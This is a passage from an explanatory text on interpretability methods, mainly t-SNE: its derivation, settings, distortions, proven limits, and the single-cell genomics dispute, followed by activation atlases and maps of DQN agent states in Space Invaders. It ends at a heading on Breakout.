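3. Repeat it with pairs from the 99th and 1st percentiles, then with pairs from nearer the middle. Limit the description to the range in which people still do better than chance.
4. In photographs that activate the unit, cover the part that the picture suggests is responsible, then cover an equal area elsewhere. The first should reduce the activation more. Use patches of several sizes and shapes, and check that the result doesn't follow simply from covering the main object.
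5. For a class output, compare the picture with photographs in every earlier layer, with same-class and different-class pairs as bounds. For a hidden unit, one can use photographs that strongly activate it in place of the same-class photographs, and random ones in place of the others. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this version, so its results need more caution.
6. If there are too many units to test by hand, use an automated score to rank them, then test a random sample from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking with people. Report the units that fail along with those that pass.

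## Computing a t-SNE map

A t-SNE map starts from a layer's representations of many inputs, such as several thousand game states. The method, which van der Maaten and Hinton published in 2008, turns the distances between these representations into probabilities. It also computes probabilities from the distances between points on the map, then moves the points until the two sets of probabilities agree as closely as possible.

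### From distances to neighbour probabilities

Let $x_i$ be the representation of input $i$. Centre a Gaussian, or bell curve, on $x_i$ and draw one of the other points at random, with chances proportional to the height of the curve at each point. The probability of drawing point $j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad p_{i|i}=0,$$

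where the width $\sigma_i$ determines how fast the curve falls.

Take three points on a line, A at 0, B at 1 and C at 5, and give all three a width of 1:

| Centre | Height of the curve at the other points | Probability of drawing them |
|---|---|---|
| A | B 0.607, C 0.000004 | B 0.99999, C 0.00001 |
| B | A 0.607, C 0.0003 | A 0.9994, C 0.0006 |
| C | A 0.000004, B 0.0003 | A 0.011, B 0.989 |

Starting from C, the probability of drawing B is 0.989, even though B is four units away and the curve is close to zero there. The probability is high because A is even further away, where the curve is 90 times lower than at B. Dividing by the total keeps only the ratio between these heights, so the probabilities show which points are relatively near but not how near they are.

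The two directions can disagree, since the probability of drawing C from B is only 0.0006. t-SNE averages them and divides by the number of points $n$, so that the similarities of all ordered pairs add up to 1:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}.$$

This gives similarities of 0.333 for A and B, 0.165 for B and C, and 0.002 for A and C. C is four times as far from B as A is, but its similarity to B is half of A's.

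Averaging the two directions makes the similarities of every point, however isolated, add up to at least $1/(2n)$, so even an isolated point affects the quality of the map. A simpler method would use one Gaussian and divide every pair's height by the total over all pairs, but the similarity of B and C would then be 0.0003. C would have almost no effect on the quality of the map, so the procedure could put it nearly anywhere.

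### Setting the width by perplexity

A single width rarely suits a whole dataset, because points are crowded in some regions and sparse in others. The user instead chooses a perplexity, and the program finds the width that produces it at each point. Perplexity is defined from the entropy $H_i$, which measures how evenly the probabilities around point $i$ are spread:

$$\text{Perp}_i = 2^{H_i}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

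If $k$ neighbours are equally likely and the rest have zero probability, the entropy is $\log_2 k$ and the perplexity is $k$. Uneven probabilities over the same $k$ neighbours give a lower perplexity. For C in the example, the probabilities 0.989 and 0.011 give a perplexity of 1.06, or effectively little more than one neighbour.

A wider curve always has a higher perplexity, so a binary search can find the width that gives the chosen perplexity. The program tries a width, keeps the half of the range that must contain the answer, and repeats. Typical perplexities are between 5 and 50.

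With three points, the perplexity can't exceed 2. If we set it to 1.5, the widths are 2.57 for A, 2.03 for B and 1.58 for C. Every point now has a probability of 0.86 for its nearer neighbour and 0.14 for the other. The similarities become 0.287 for A and B, 0.167 for B and C, and 0.047 for A and C. The similarity for A and C is about 25 times its previous value, because C now has a probability of 0.14 when the curve is centred on A.

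The isolated point has the narrowest curve because its two neighbours are at nearly equal distances, 4 and 5, and only a narrow curve can favour the nearer one by 0.86 to 0.14. In a dataset with thousands of points, however, the curves are usually narrowest where the points are most crowded.

Adjusting the width removes differences in scale. If every distance from a point doubles, its width doubles too, and its probabilities stay the same. A tight group of states and a loose one can therefore have the same probabilities, so the size of a cluster on the finished map may not reflect how spread out its states were in the original data.

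### Similarities on the map

Let $y_i$ be the position of input $i$ on the map. t-SNE defines the similarity of two map points with a Student-t curve, which gives the method the "t" in its name:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}, \qquad q_{ii}=0.$$

The map uses the same curve for every point, with no width to adjust.

SNE, an earlier method by Hinton and Roweis, used Gaussians for both the data and the map, and its maps were crowded in the middle because a flat map has too little space. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only 4. A representation can therefore have many points at a moderate distance from a given point, and a flat map that shows the near neighbours accurately has no room for them at the right distance. SNE had to place them too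 far out, where each exerted a slight pull towards the centre. Together, these pulls squeezed the clusters into one mass.

The Student-t curve has a heavier tail, meaning that it falls more slowly at long distances:

| Distance $d$ | Gaussian, $\exp(-d^2/2)$ | Student-t, $1/(1+d^2)$ | Distance at which the Student-t curve equals the Gaussian value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.200 | 2.5 |
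| 3 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 0.059 | 54.6 |

If we ignore the division by the total, the last column shows how far apart two map points must be to match a given distance in the data. A distance of 1 shrinks slightly, while a distance of 4 grows to almost 55. The division changes the figures but not the pattern. Near neighbours stay close and moderately distant points move much further out, so some of the white space between clusters comes from the curve and not from the data.

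### The cost of a bad map

t-SNE measures the mismatch between the two sets of similarities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$L = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},$$

which is zero only if every $q_{ij}$ equals its $p_{ij}$. Each logarithm is multiplied by $p_{ij}$, so the sum depends mostly on pairs that are similar in the data. Placing two true neighbours far apart makes $q_{ij}$ tiny where $p_{ij}$ is large, and the cost is high. Placing two strangers together costs less. It uses up some of the map's total similarity, which must add up to 1, and leaves less for the true neighbours.

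With the widths of the three points fixed at 1, placing them all on the same spot in the map joins A to C and gives a loss of 0.44. Placing B and C one unit apart and A ten units from both separates A from its neighbour B and gives a loss of 2.0. The loss rises to 5.1 if A is a hundred units away.

### Attraction and repulsion

To find out which way each point should move, it helps to write the Student-t values as $w_{ij} = 1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$ and their total as $Z$, so that $q_{ij}=w_{ij}/Z$. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, an article about maps of gene activity in cells, split the cost into

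$$L = \text{constant} - \sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log w_{ij} + \log Z.$$

The middle term falls when neighbours move closer together, and the last term falls when all the points spread out. Differentiating each term with respect to $y_i$, and remembering that every pair occurs twice in the sums, gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j) \;-\; 4\sum_{j\neq i}q_{ij}w_{ij}(y_i-y_j) = 4\sum_{j\neq i}(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,w_{ij}\,(y_i-y_j).$$

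Gradient descent moves each point against its gradient, so the first sum pulls $y_i$ towards its neighbours in the data, and the second pushes it away from every other point on the map. If $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$, points $i$ and $j$ are too far apart on the map, and the pull between them is stronger than the push.

In the map with A ten units away, B pulls A with a force of 0.13 and C pushes it away with a force of 0.003, so A moves back towards B. For a given mismatch, the force is strongest when two points are one unit apart. At long distances it falls only in inverse proportion to the distance, so it can still reunite parts of a cluster that separated early on. *Force-directed* programs for drawing networks also balance attraction against repulsion, and *BH-tsNET, FIt-tsNET, L-tsNET* (2025) draws this comparison explicitly while adapting t-SNE to network drawing.

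Each step also repeats part of the previous one, which is called momentum and speeds up the descent:

$$y_i^{(t)} = y_i^{(t-1)} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} + \mu\,\big(y_i^{(t-1)}-y_i^{(t-2)}\big).$$

Van der Maaten and Hinton used 1,000 steps, with the momentum $\mu$ at 0.5 for the first 250 and 0.8 afterwards. Some programs leave out the factor of 4 in the gradient, so the same learning rate $\eta$ can produce steps of different sizes in different programs.

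t-SNE minimises a function with many local minima, so gradient descent may finish in a different one on each run. Van der Maaten and Hinton found that map quality varied little between runs. This suggests that different runs preserve neighbourhoods about equally well, but two maps of equal quality can still arrange their clusters differently.

### Principal components and the starting positions

Most users first shorten the representations by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps only the coordinates along the first few. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 coordinates to speed up calculating distances and remove some noise. Kobak and Berens kept 50 and found that this saved time but changed their maps little. They were working with gene data, so for a network's activations one can check how much of the variance PCA discarded.

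The original method starts with random positions close to the centre of the map. Kobak and Berens tested the effect of the starting positions with 15,500 artificial points in 15 clusters, which belonged to three larger groups. From a random start, t-SNE displayed the clusters correctly but put the isolated ones in arbitrary places, so the map did not show the three groups. When they started from the first two principal components, the map preserved just as many near neighbours and much more of the large-scale arrangement. They first shrank these coordinates to a standard deviation of 0.0001, because gradient descent often fails if the points begin far apart.

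Kobak and Berens argue that a random start imposes a structure on the map just as a PCA start does, but an arbitrary one. However, PCA can miss a small, isolated cluster because a few points contribute little to the variance. In one of their datasets, such clusters ended up in the middle of the map.

*UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that the starting positions matter, because local updates cannot recover a large-scale arrangement that was absent at the start. The argument is for UMAP, a related mapping method, but experiments by Kobak and Linderman suggest that it also applies to t-SNE. According to *Statistical embedding* (2021), in these experiments the two methods preserved global structure equally badly from random starting positions and equally well from informative ones.

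*Statistical embedding* still gives random starting positions as the default for t-SNE, but *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* (2023) reports that most implementations now use PCA to set them. Older maps are therefore more likely to arrange clusters arbitrarily.

### Early exaggeration

At the start of the descent, programs multiply every $p_{ij}$ by a constant $\alpha$, which strengthens the attraction and leaves the repulsion unchanged. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 steps. The usual setting now is 12 for the first 250 steps, which van der Maaten (2014) used in *Accelerating t-SNE using Tree-Based Algorithms*.

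Two points with $p_{ij}=0.0001$ and $q_{ij}=0.0003$ normally repel each other, because $p_{ij}$ is less than $q_{ij}$. Multiplying $p_{ij}$ by 12 raises it to 0.0012, and the points attract. Points with many neighbours in common therefore contract into tight clumps with empty space between them, and whole clumps can move past one another to better positions. The program then removes the factor, and each clump expands until attraction and repulsion balance.

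Exaggeration matters more for large datasets, where clusters have less room to move. It helps gradient descent find a good arrangement and does not change the final cost function, as long as the program turns it off.

### The Barnes–Hut approximation

Exact t-SNE compares every point with every other point at each step, which means about 4.9 billion ordered pairs for 70,000 points. Van der Maaten and Hinton considered the method impractical beyond roughly 10,000 points. Van der Maaten's 2014 version reduces the work in two ways.

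To compute the attraction, the algorithm keeps only the probabilities for each point's nearest neighbours and sets the rest, which are already nearly zero, to zero. The number of neighbours is three times the perplexity, so a perplexity of 50 gives 150 neighbours per point, or 10.5 million probabilities for the 70,000 points. A search tree finds the neighbours without measuring the distance between every pair of points.

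The repulsion acts between all pairs, so the program can't simply drop the distant ones. It uses a method that astronomers Barnes and Hut devised for the gravity of many bodies. The program divides the map into four squares, divides each of these into four again, and continues until no square contains more than one point. For every square it stores the number of points, $N_{\text{cell}}$, and their average position, $y_{\text{cell}}$. If a square is small and far from $y_i$, its points all push $y_i$ in nearly the same way, so the program calculates one force from the average position and multiplies it by $N_{\text{cell}}$. It does this whenever

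$$\frac{r_{\text{cell}}}{\|y_i-y_{\text{cell}}\|^2} < \theta,$$

where $r_{\text{cell}}$ is the diagonal of the square. With $\theta = 0.5$, a square with a diagonal of 2 qualifies at a distance of 10, where the ratio is 0.02. At a distance of 1.5 the ratio is 0.89, and the program examines the four smaller squares inside it. Setting $\theta$ to zero means calculating every repulsive force separately.

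The time now grows in proportion to $n\log n$ instead of $n^2$, and the memory in proportion to $n$. With $\theta=0.5$, van der Maaten mapped 70,000 handwritten digits in 751 seconds on a laptop, and 1.1 million short segments of speech in under four hours. He measured how often a digit's nearest neighbour on the map had a different label, which tests only small neighbourhoods, and found a negligible difference from exact t-SNE. He never ran the exact method on all 70,000 digits, which would have taken days. In the first version of the work, *Barnes-Hut-SNE* (van der Maaten, 2013), he notes that the approximation has no guaranteed limit on its error.

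Kobak and Berens found Barnes–Hut too slow for datasets much larger than 100,000 points. They used FIt-SNE, which calculates the repulsion on a regular grid and takes time proportional to the number of points. It mapped a million points in 29 minutes on a four-core computer.

### Adding a new point

t-SNE calculates a position for each input in the dataset, but it doesn't produce a rule for turning a representation into a position. When an agent reaches a new state after the map is finished, there is no formula into which one could put its 512 numbers.

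Running the method again with the new point included changes the probabilities for the old points. If we add D at position 2 to the three points on the line, with all widths still 1, the probability of drawing A from B falls from 0.999 to 0.500, because D is as near to B as A is. The probability of drawing B from C falls from 0.989 to 0.029. In a dataset of thousands, one more point has much less influence, but a new run may still produce a different arrangement, which would make the two maps hard to compare.

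One can instead keep the old map fixed and estimate where the new point belongs. Kobak and Berens find its ten nearest neighbours in the original data and place it at the median of their map positions. When they removed 100 cells from a map one at a time and put them back this way, most returned to their own cluster. The method assumes that the dataset contains similar points. A state unlike anything in the sample still has ten nearest neighbours, so it is also placed among familiar states. The map doesn't show this error, but it can be detected from the state's distances to those neighbours in the original space.

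Parametric t-SNE does produce a rule. Van der Maaten (2009), in *Learning a Parametric Embedding by Preserving Local Structure*, trains a neural network $f_W$ that takes in a representation and outputs a map position, $y_i=f_W(x_i)$. The cost can stay the same, but the descent adjusts the network's weights $W$ instead of moving each point separately:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial W}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i}.$$

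After training, the mapping network can place a new state in one pass without moving the old points. Because all the points share one set of weights, the network can't place each of them freely. Kobak and Berens suggest that this helps to keep similar clusters near each other. But training is more complicated, and the network gives a position to any input, including states far from those used to train it.

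## Choosing settings and reading the map

t-SNE keeps near neighbours together where it can, so the neighbourhoods are the most trustworthy part of a map. The sizes of clusters, the gaps between them and the density of their points depend heavily on the algorithm and its settings. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, showed this with small artificial datasets whose structure they knew in advance. They mapped each one at several perplexities, mostly for 5,000 steps.

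### What a map distorts

In one two-dimensional dataset, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but the two looked about the same size on the t-SNE maps. This happens because t-SNE sets a separate width for each point, which expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones. A lack of space can't explain it, since the data were already two-dimensional.

The same adjustment hides differences in density. Another dataset had two groups of 75 points with the same centre in 50 dimensions, one packed 50 times as tightly as the other. At perplexity 30, the map correctly showed the tight group inside the loose one, but made it far too large. At perplexity 50, the loose group became a ring, which a reader could mistake for a loop in the data.

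Distances between clusters are also unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. The map showed these distances well at perplexity 50, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried, including 50, showed the distances well. A setting that suits a small sample may therefore fail on the full dataset.

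Some clusters on a t-SNE map don't exist in the data. A sample of 500 points from a single Gaussian in 100 dimensions has no clusters, yet its map showed dramatic clusters at perplexity 2. At that setting, t-SNE considers only about two nearest neighbours for each point, and every point has nearest neighbours even in random data. At perplexity 30 the points spread out evenly, which is accurate because points from a high-dimensional Gaussian are all roughly the same distance apart.

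A single run can mislead too. For points along a knotted loop, five runs at perplexity 2 gave a circle twice and a falsely broken loop three times, while five runs at perplexity 50 gave the same picture every time. Stopping too early can also distort the map. Maps of two simple clusters looked pinched, almost like lines or single points, when the run ended after 10 to 120 steps.

t-SNE sometimes preserves the shape of the data. Two parallel lines of 75 points each looked nearly right over a range of perplexities, though they curved slightly outward. But finding that range takes several maps, and with real data nobody knows the right shape beforehand.

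### What the proofs guarantee

t-SNE can provably find real clusters. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (2017), Linderman and Steinerberger proved that when the data has well-separated clusters, points from the same cluster move towards each other during early exaggeration, the phase in which the program strengthens the attraction between neighbours. Arora, Hu and Kothari point out in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) that this doesn't rule out whole clusters landing on top of one another. They proved that the clusters also stay apart if they are far enough apart in the data and have a suitable distribution, such as a Gaussian.

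Under these guarantees, clear clusters in the data will also appear on the map. Someone reading a map needs to infer in the other direction, from clusters on the map to clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the strength of the clusters in the data can't be inferred from the map.

They measure strength mainly by the silhouette score. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

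$$S(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}},$$

averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for compact, distant clusters, about 0 when there is hardly any separation, and negative when the clusters overlap.

According to the theorem, for any number $\epsilon$ above 0 and up to 1, any dataset divided into clusters of at least two points has a counterpart with $\epsilon$ times its silhouette score, and t-SNE can converge to exactly the same maps for both at every perplexity. Even a map with two clusters each shrunk to a single point, which has a perfect silhouette score of 1, can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

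The proof depends on a property of the neighbour probabilities. If we add a constant $C$ to every squared distance, each term of the Gaussian formula changes by the same factor, which then cancels:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

Suppose every point is 1 unit from each member of its own cluster and 4 units from each member of the other. The silhouette score is 0.75. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances raises the distances to 31.64 and 31.87 and lowers the score to 0.007. All the points are now almost equally far apart, but t-SNE produces the same maps. The order of the distances hasn't changed, so each point still has the same nearest neighbours.

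The construction may need $n-1$ dimensions for $n$ points, so a layer with 512 units can't always contain an exact counterpart for a map of 10,000 states. The effect still appears approximately in ordinary data. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances between points became more alike as the dimension increased, but the maps looked much the same. Reducing the data by PCA before running t-SNE breaks the exact equality, but very different datasets still gave similar maps.

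Random noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Because t-SNE ignores this constant, it may reveal clusters that the noise had hidden. Neat clusters on a map can therefore mean either that t-SNE has exaggerated a slight difference or that it has removed noise from a real one, and we can't tell which from the map alone.

t-SNE can also miss clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the map showed both. Adding one point at the average of all the others destroyed the pattern. In so many dimensions, the average is closer to most points than any other point is. Two points from a standard Gaussian in 2,000 dimensions are typically 63 units apart, for example, but only 45 units from the centre. The added point became nearly everyone's nearest neighbour and drew the clusters together.

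t-SNE maps also understate how isolated an outlier is, because every point keeps a minimum share of the total similarity, which pulls even a very distant point towards the rest. Bergam and colleagues proved that, on a map of many points, the gap around an outlier can't be much more than 3.3 times the width of all the other points (or 3.3 units, if that width is below 1). In practice the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. Distances between the original representations are therefore a better guide to unusual states.

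### The dispute over maps of cells

The hardest tests of these maps come from biology, where each point is a cell described by the activity of thousands of genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP maps with its 30 nearest in the gene data. They used the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of cells on either list that appear on both. The average distance was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

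Some of this loss occurs before the mapping, because biologists usually reduce the data with PCA first. But even when Chari and Pachter compared the maps with the PCA coordinates, the average distance was above 0.8, or about 10 shared neighbours at most. The maps also preserved the large-scale arrangement poorly. When Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from each other, the rankings on the maps had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the gene data.

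In their best-known experiment, Chari and Pachter trained a network to arrange the cells in the shape of an elephant. By two measures, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as the t-SNE and UMAP maps did. Chari and Pachter concluded that these popular maps are arbitrary and counter-productive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They therefore examined each cell's ten nearest neighbours on the map:

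| | t-SNE and UMAP | First two principal components and elephant |
|---|---|---|
| Map neighbours that are also neighbours in the gene data | 15 to 40% | below 5% |
| Map neighbours of the same cell type | above 90% | below 62% |

One objection is that the cell types came from clustering the gene data, so a method that groups similar cells has an advantage. Chari and Pachter had raised a related problem: common software passes the same list of neighbours to the clustering and mapping programs, so their results agree partly because they share an input. Lause and colleagues answered the objection with simulated cells whose types they had set themselves. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

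Researchers still disagree about whether a map makes cell types easier or harder to identify. Chari and Pachter predicted a cell's type from its 50 nearest neighbours and did consistently worse on the maps than in higher dimensions. Lause and colleagues used ten neighbours and did as well or better on the maps. The two teams also used different datasets, so neither result settles the question.

Lause and colleagues also found much higher silhouette scores for the maps than for the gene data. They take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are uninformative. But Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can also raise the score of barely separated data, so a higher score isn't evidence of a better map. The simulated cells are stronger evidence, because their types were known.

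The measurements support reading a map by region. Adjacent points usually belong to the same type, but most are not among each other's nearest neighbours in the data. Both teams advise against calculating anything from positions on the map, but they still disagree about whether it is a good place to look for hypotheses. The evidence supports Lause and colleagues' view that it is, provided that someone then tests each hypothesis on the original data.

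### Measuring a map and choosing its settings

The share of neighbours that a map preserves is easy to calculate. If $N_k(x_i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of point $i$ in the data and $N_k(y_i)$ the corresponding set on the map, the score is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(x_i)\cap N_k(y_i)|}{k}.$$

A random arrangement would score about $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.001 for ten neighbours among 10,000 points. A score of 0.15 is therefore far better than chance, even though the map has lost 85 per cent of the neighbours. Colouring each point by the share of its neighbours that the map preserves shows which parts of the map are least reliable.

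Kobak and Berens used this score with $k=10$, and two others for larger structure. One applies the same formula to the averages of whole clusters. The other is Spearman's rank correlation between distances in the data and distances on the map. They obtained these results for their 15,500 artificial points:

| Score | First two principal components | t-SNE with default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest points preserved | 0.00 | 0.13 |
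| Nearest clusters preserved | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Correlation of distances | 0.85 | 0.51 |

In t-SNE maps of 23,822 mouse brain cells, starting from the principal components improved the correlation between distances in the map and in the original data. A higher perplexity preserved more of the neighbouring clusters but fewer of each point's nearest neighbours. Raising the learning rate to about a tenth of the sample size preserved more of those nearest neighbours, but raising it further did not help.

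Kobak and Berens recommend starting from PCA, using perplexities of 30 and $n/100$ together, and setting the learning rate to $n/12$ if that is more than 200. For 20,000 states, that gives perplexities of 30 and 200 and a learning rate of about 1,700. Well above 100,000 points, the $n/100$ perplexity takes too long to compute, so they map a random sample of 25,000 points, place the rest beside their nearest neighbours, and use the result as the starting position for a run at perplexity 30. They keep the attraction four times as strong as usual throughout that run, because clusters in very large maps otherwise expand until they touch.

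These settings were tuned on cells, which fall into types and subtypes, and a network's representations may be organised differently. A large perplexity can also pull a small, isolated cluster towards unrelated ones, because the cluster has too few points to supply all the neighbours each point needs. A second map that uses only perplexity 30 is therefore useful for studying rare states.

### Other mapping methods

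Principal components, UMAP and PaCMAP are the main alternatives to t-SNE, and each preserves something different:

| Method | What it aims to preserve | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Principal components | The directions of greatest variance | Small groups, and anything outside the components shown |
| t-SNE | Nearest neighbours | Cluster sizes and distances between clusters |
| UMAP | Nearest neighbours, with stronger attraction | The same, and some divisions within clusters |
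| PaCMAP | Nearest neighbours and some of the large-scale arrangement | Exact distances |

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on four datasets. t-SNE preserved local structure best, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, a method designed to preserve all distances, did best on global structure. For 485,900 paragraphs from Wikipedia, the first two principal components captured only 6.6 per cent of the variance, and the PCA map was a blur. UMAP separated broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries.

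t-SNE did badly where the data changed gradually. In a dataset of 20,300 cells from developing brain tissue, it showed separate clusters and hid the continuous development from one stage to the next. Two methods based on random walks between neighbours, Laplacian eigenmaps and PHATE, showed that development. On a map of 3,450 human genomes, a person with parents from different continents may appear inside one population's cluster instead of between the two. An empty gap between clusters on a t-SNE or UMAP map is therefore weak evidence that nothing lies between them.

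PaCMAP, from 2021, attracts some pairs of points at moderate distances as well as near neighbours, which helps to arrange the clusters. De Bodt and colleagues did not include it in their comparison. The three scores from the previous section apply to any of these methods and are a better basis for choosing between them than how neat the maps look.

### Reruns and clusters in the original space

To find out whether a pattern depends on chance, one runs t-SNE several times from different random positions and measures how far two maps $a$ and $b$ agree:

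$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(y_i^{a})\cap N_k(y_i^{b})|}{k}.$$

Rotating or mirroring a map doesn't change this number. If $A_{10}$ is high but the correlation between distances on the two maps is low, the neighbourhoods are stable and the arrangement of the clusters is not. The starting positions must be random for this test, because PCA gives every run the same ones and the runs then agree almost automatically.

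Repeating the comparison at different perplexities, such as 10, 30 and 100, can expose false clumps like those in the random data, which disappeared at a higher perplexity. A pattern that appears in every run may still not be real, because all the runs rely on neighbour probabilities and share their biases.

The stronger test is to look for the clusters in the original representations, by running a clustering method that doesn't use the map and colouring the map by the result. One such method is k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. If a cluster on the map contains a mixture of colours, either the map or the clustering method has grouped those points wrongly. It is then better to calculate the silhouette score from the original distances, since the score on the map may be inflated.

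It also helps to map shuffled data with the same settings. Shuffling each unit's activations independently among the inputs preserves the unit's range of values but removes the relations between units. If the map of the shuffled data has equally distinct clusters, the clusters on the real map don't show that the layer's units jointly separate the inputs.

Biologists have developed tools for similar checks. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (Xia, Lee and Li, 2024) describes one that also helps to choose settings for t-SNE and UMAP.

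### Activation atlases

A map shows which inputs produce similar activations in a layer, but not what those inputs have in common. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, by Carter and colleagues, combines a map with feature visualisation to address this. They used UMAP to place a million GoogLeNet activations, each from a different ImageNet photograph, on a plane. They then divided the plane into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell, and synthesised an image for each average. They also labelled each cell with the class that its average activation supports most.

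In the atlas for layer mixed4c, a path runs down from animal heads through fur and legs to bare ground, then to beaches and water. Such paths are smooth on the map, but Carter and colleagues caution that they don't know how the paths run in the original space. They found that 100,000 activations were often enough for a good atlas.

For single classes, they generally got better results from t-SNE. They compared two classes by plotting the activations that support each one. In the plot for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one activation on the shark side seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. So they pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and GoogLeNet's top class changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball".

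Carter and colleagues tested ten patches chosen in this way, each on 1,000 photographs of the original class. The patches changed the top class to the intended one in about two in five photographs, and in about half when they could choose the best corner and size. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the objects weren't working merely by covering up evidence for the original class. This is better support than most feature visualisations have, because the atlas led to a prediction about real photographs that often came true. However, they chose the examples themselves and used a single network, and they report that not every comparison between classes produces such a patch.

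Averaging can hide differences between the activations in a cell. Suppose 60 activations are (4, 0) and 40 are (0, 4). Their average is (2.4, 1.6), so the synthetic image will show a mixture of two patterns that never occurred together. A finer grid might separate them, but only if UMAP placed them apart, and the choice of grid size is somewhat arbitrary. One can detect the problem by calculating the average cosine similarity between the activations in a cell and their mean, which is 1 if they all point the same way and 0.72 in this example. Looking at a few of the original photographs from the cell would then show what the two patterns are.

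## Mapping the states of a game-playing agent

An activation atlas starts from a fixed collection of photographs. An agent has no such collection, so researchers let it play and map the states it meets:

1. Stop training and let the agent play for several hours of game time.
2. At every decision, save the activations of one hidden layer along with the screen, the estimated value, the action, the reward and the time.
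3. Run t-SNE on the activations alone.
4. Colour the points by a known quantity, such as the estimated value or the number of lives left.
5. Look at the screens behind the points in each region and work out what they have in common.

t-SNE never receives the quantities used for colouring. If states with full oxygen tanks lie together, the activations must carry information about oxygen, or about something that goes with it. Estimated value is a special case, because states that are close together in a DQN's last hidden layer have similar action values even if the network is untrained. A smooth change from low to high values across a map is therefore weak evidence that training has organised the states.

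### The Space Invaders map

In Space Invaders, the player moves a gun along the bottom of the screen, shelters behind orange bunkers and shoots at rows of enemy ships. Mnih and colleagues let their DQN play for two hours of game time. The game runs at 60 frames a second and the DQN chooses an action on every fourth frame, which gives about 108,000 states. They mapped the last hidden layer's activations for these states and coloured each point by the DQN's estimate of the state's value.

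Neighbouring points mostly came from screens that look alike, as Mnih and colleagues had expected. But some screens from near the end of a level lay close together and had similar values even though they looked different. Mnih and colleagues attribute this to the bunkers, which matter little once few ships remain. The DQN gave high values to both full and nearly cleared screens, because clearing a screen brings a new one full of ships. Partly cleared screens had lower values because they offered less immediate reward.

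The explanation about the bunkers is plausible, but the map doesn't test it. One could test it by erasing the bunkers from a late screen and an early one, then running the original and edited screens through the network. If the explanation is right, erasing the bunkers should change the activations much less for the late screen.

Mnih and colleagues also mapped 30 minutes of human play together with the two hours of agent play, using the DQN's activations for both. The human and agent states formed overlapping clusters. The researchers concluded that the DQN's representations generalise to states produced by other policies, and that the agent follows sequences of states similar to those in human play.

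The overlap only weakly supports either conclusion. A half-cleared level looks much the same whoever is playing, so a map of the raw pixels might also have mixed the two kinds of play. t-SNE also pulls unusual points towards the rest, which can hide human states unlike any the agent encountered. The overlap also does not show that the DQN correctly estimated the values of the human's states.

A better measure would be to find each human state's ten nearest neighbours in the original 512 dimensions, excluding states from the same game, and count how many come from the agent. If the human supplied a fifth of all the states and the two kinds of play were thoroughly mixed, the count should be about eight.

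### Breakout

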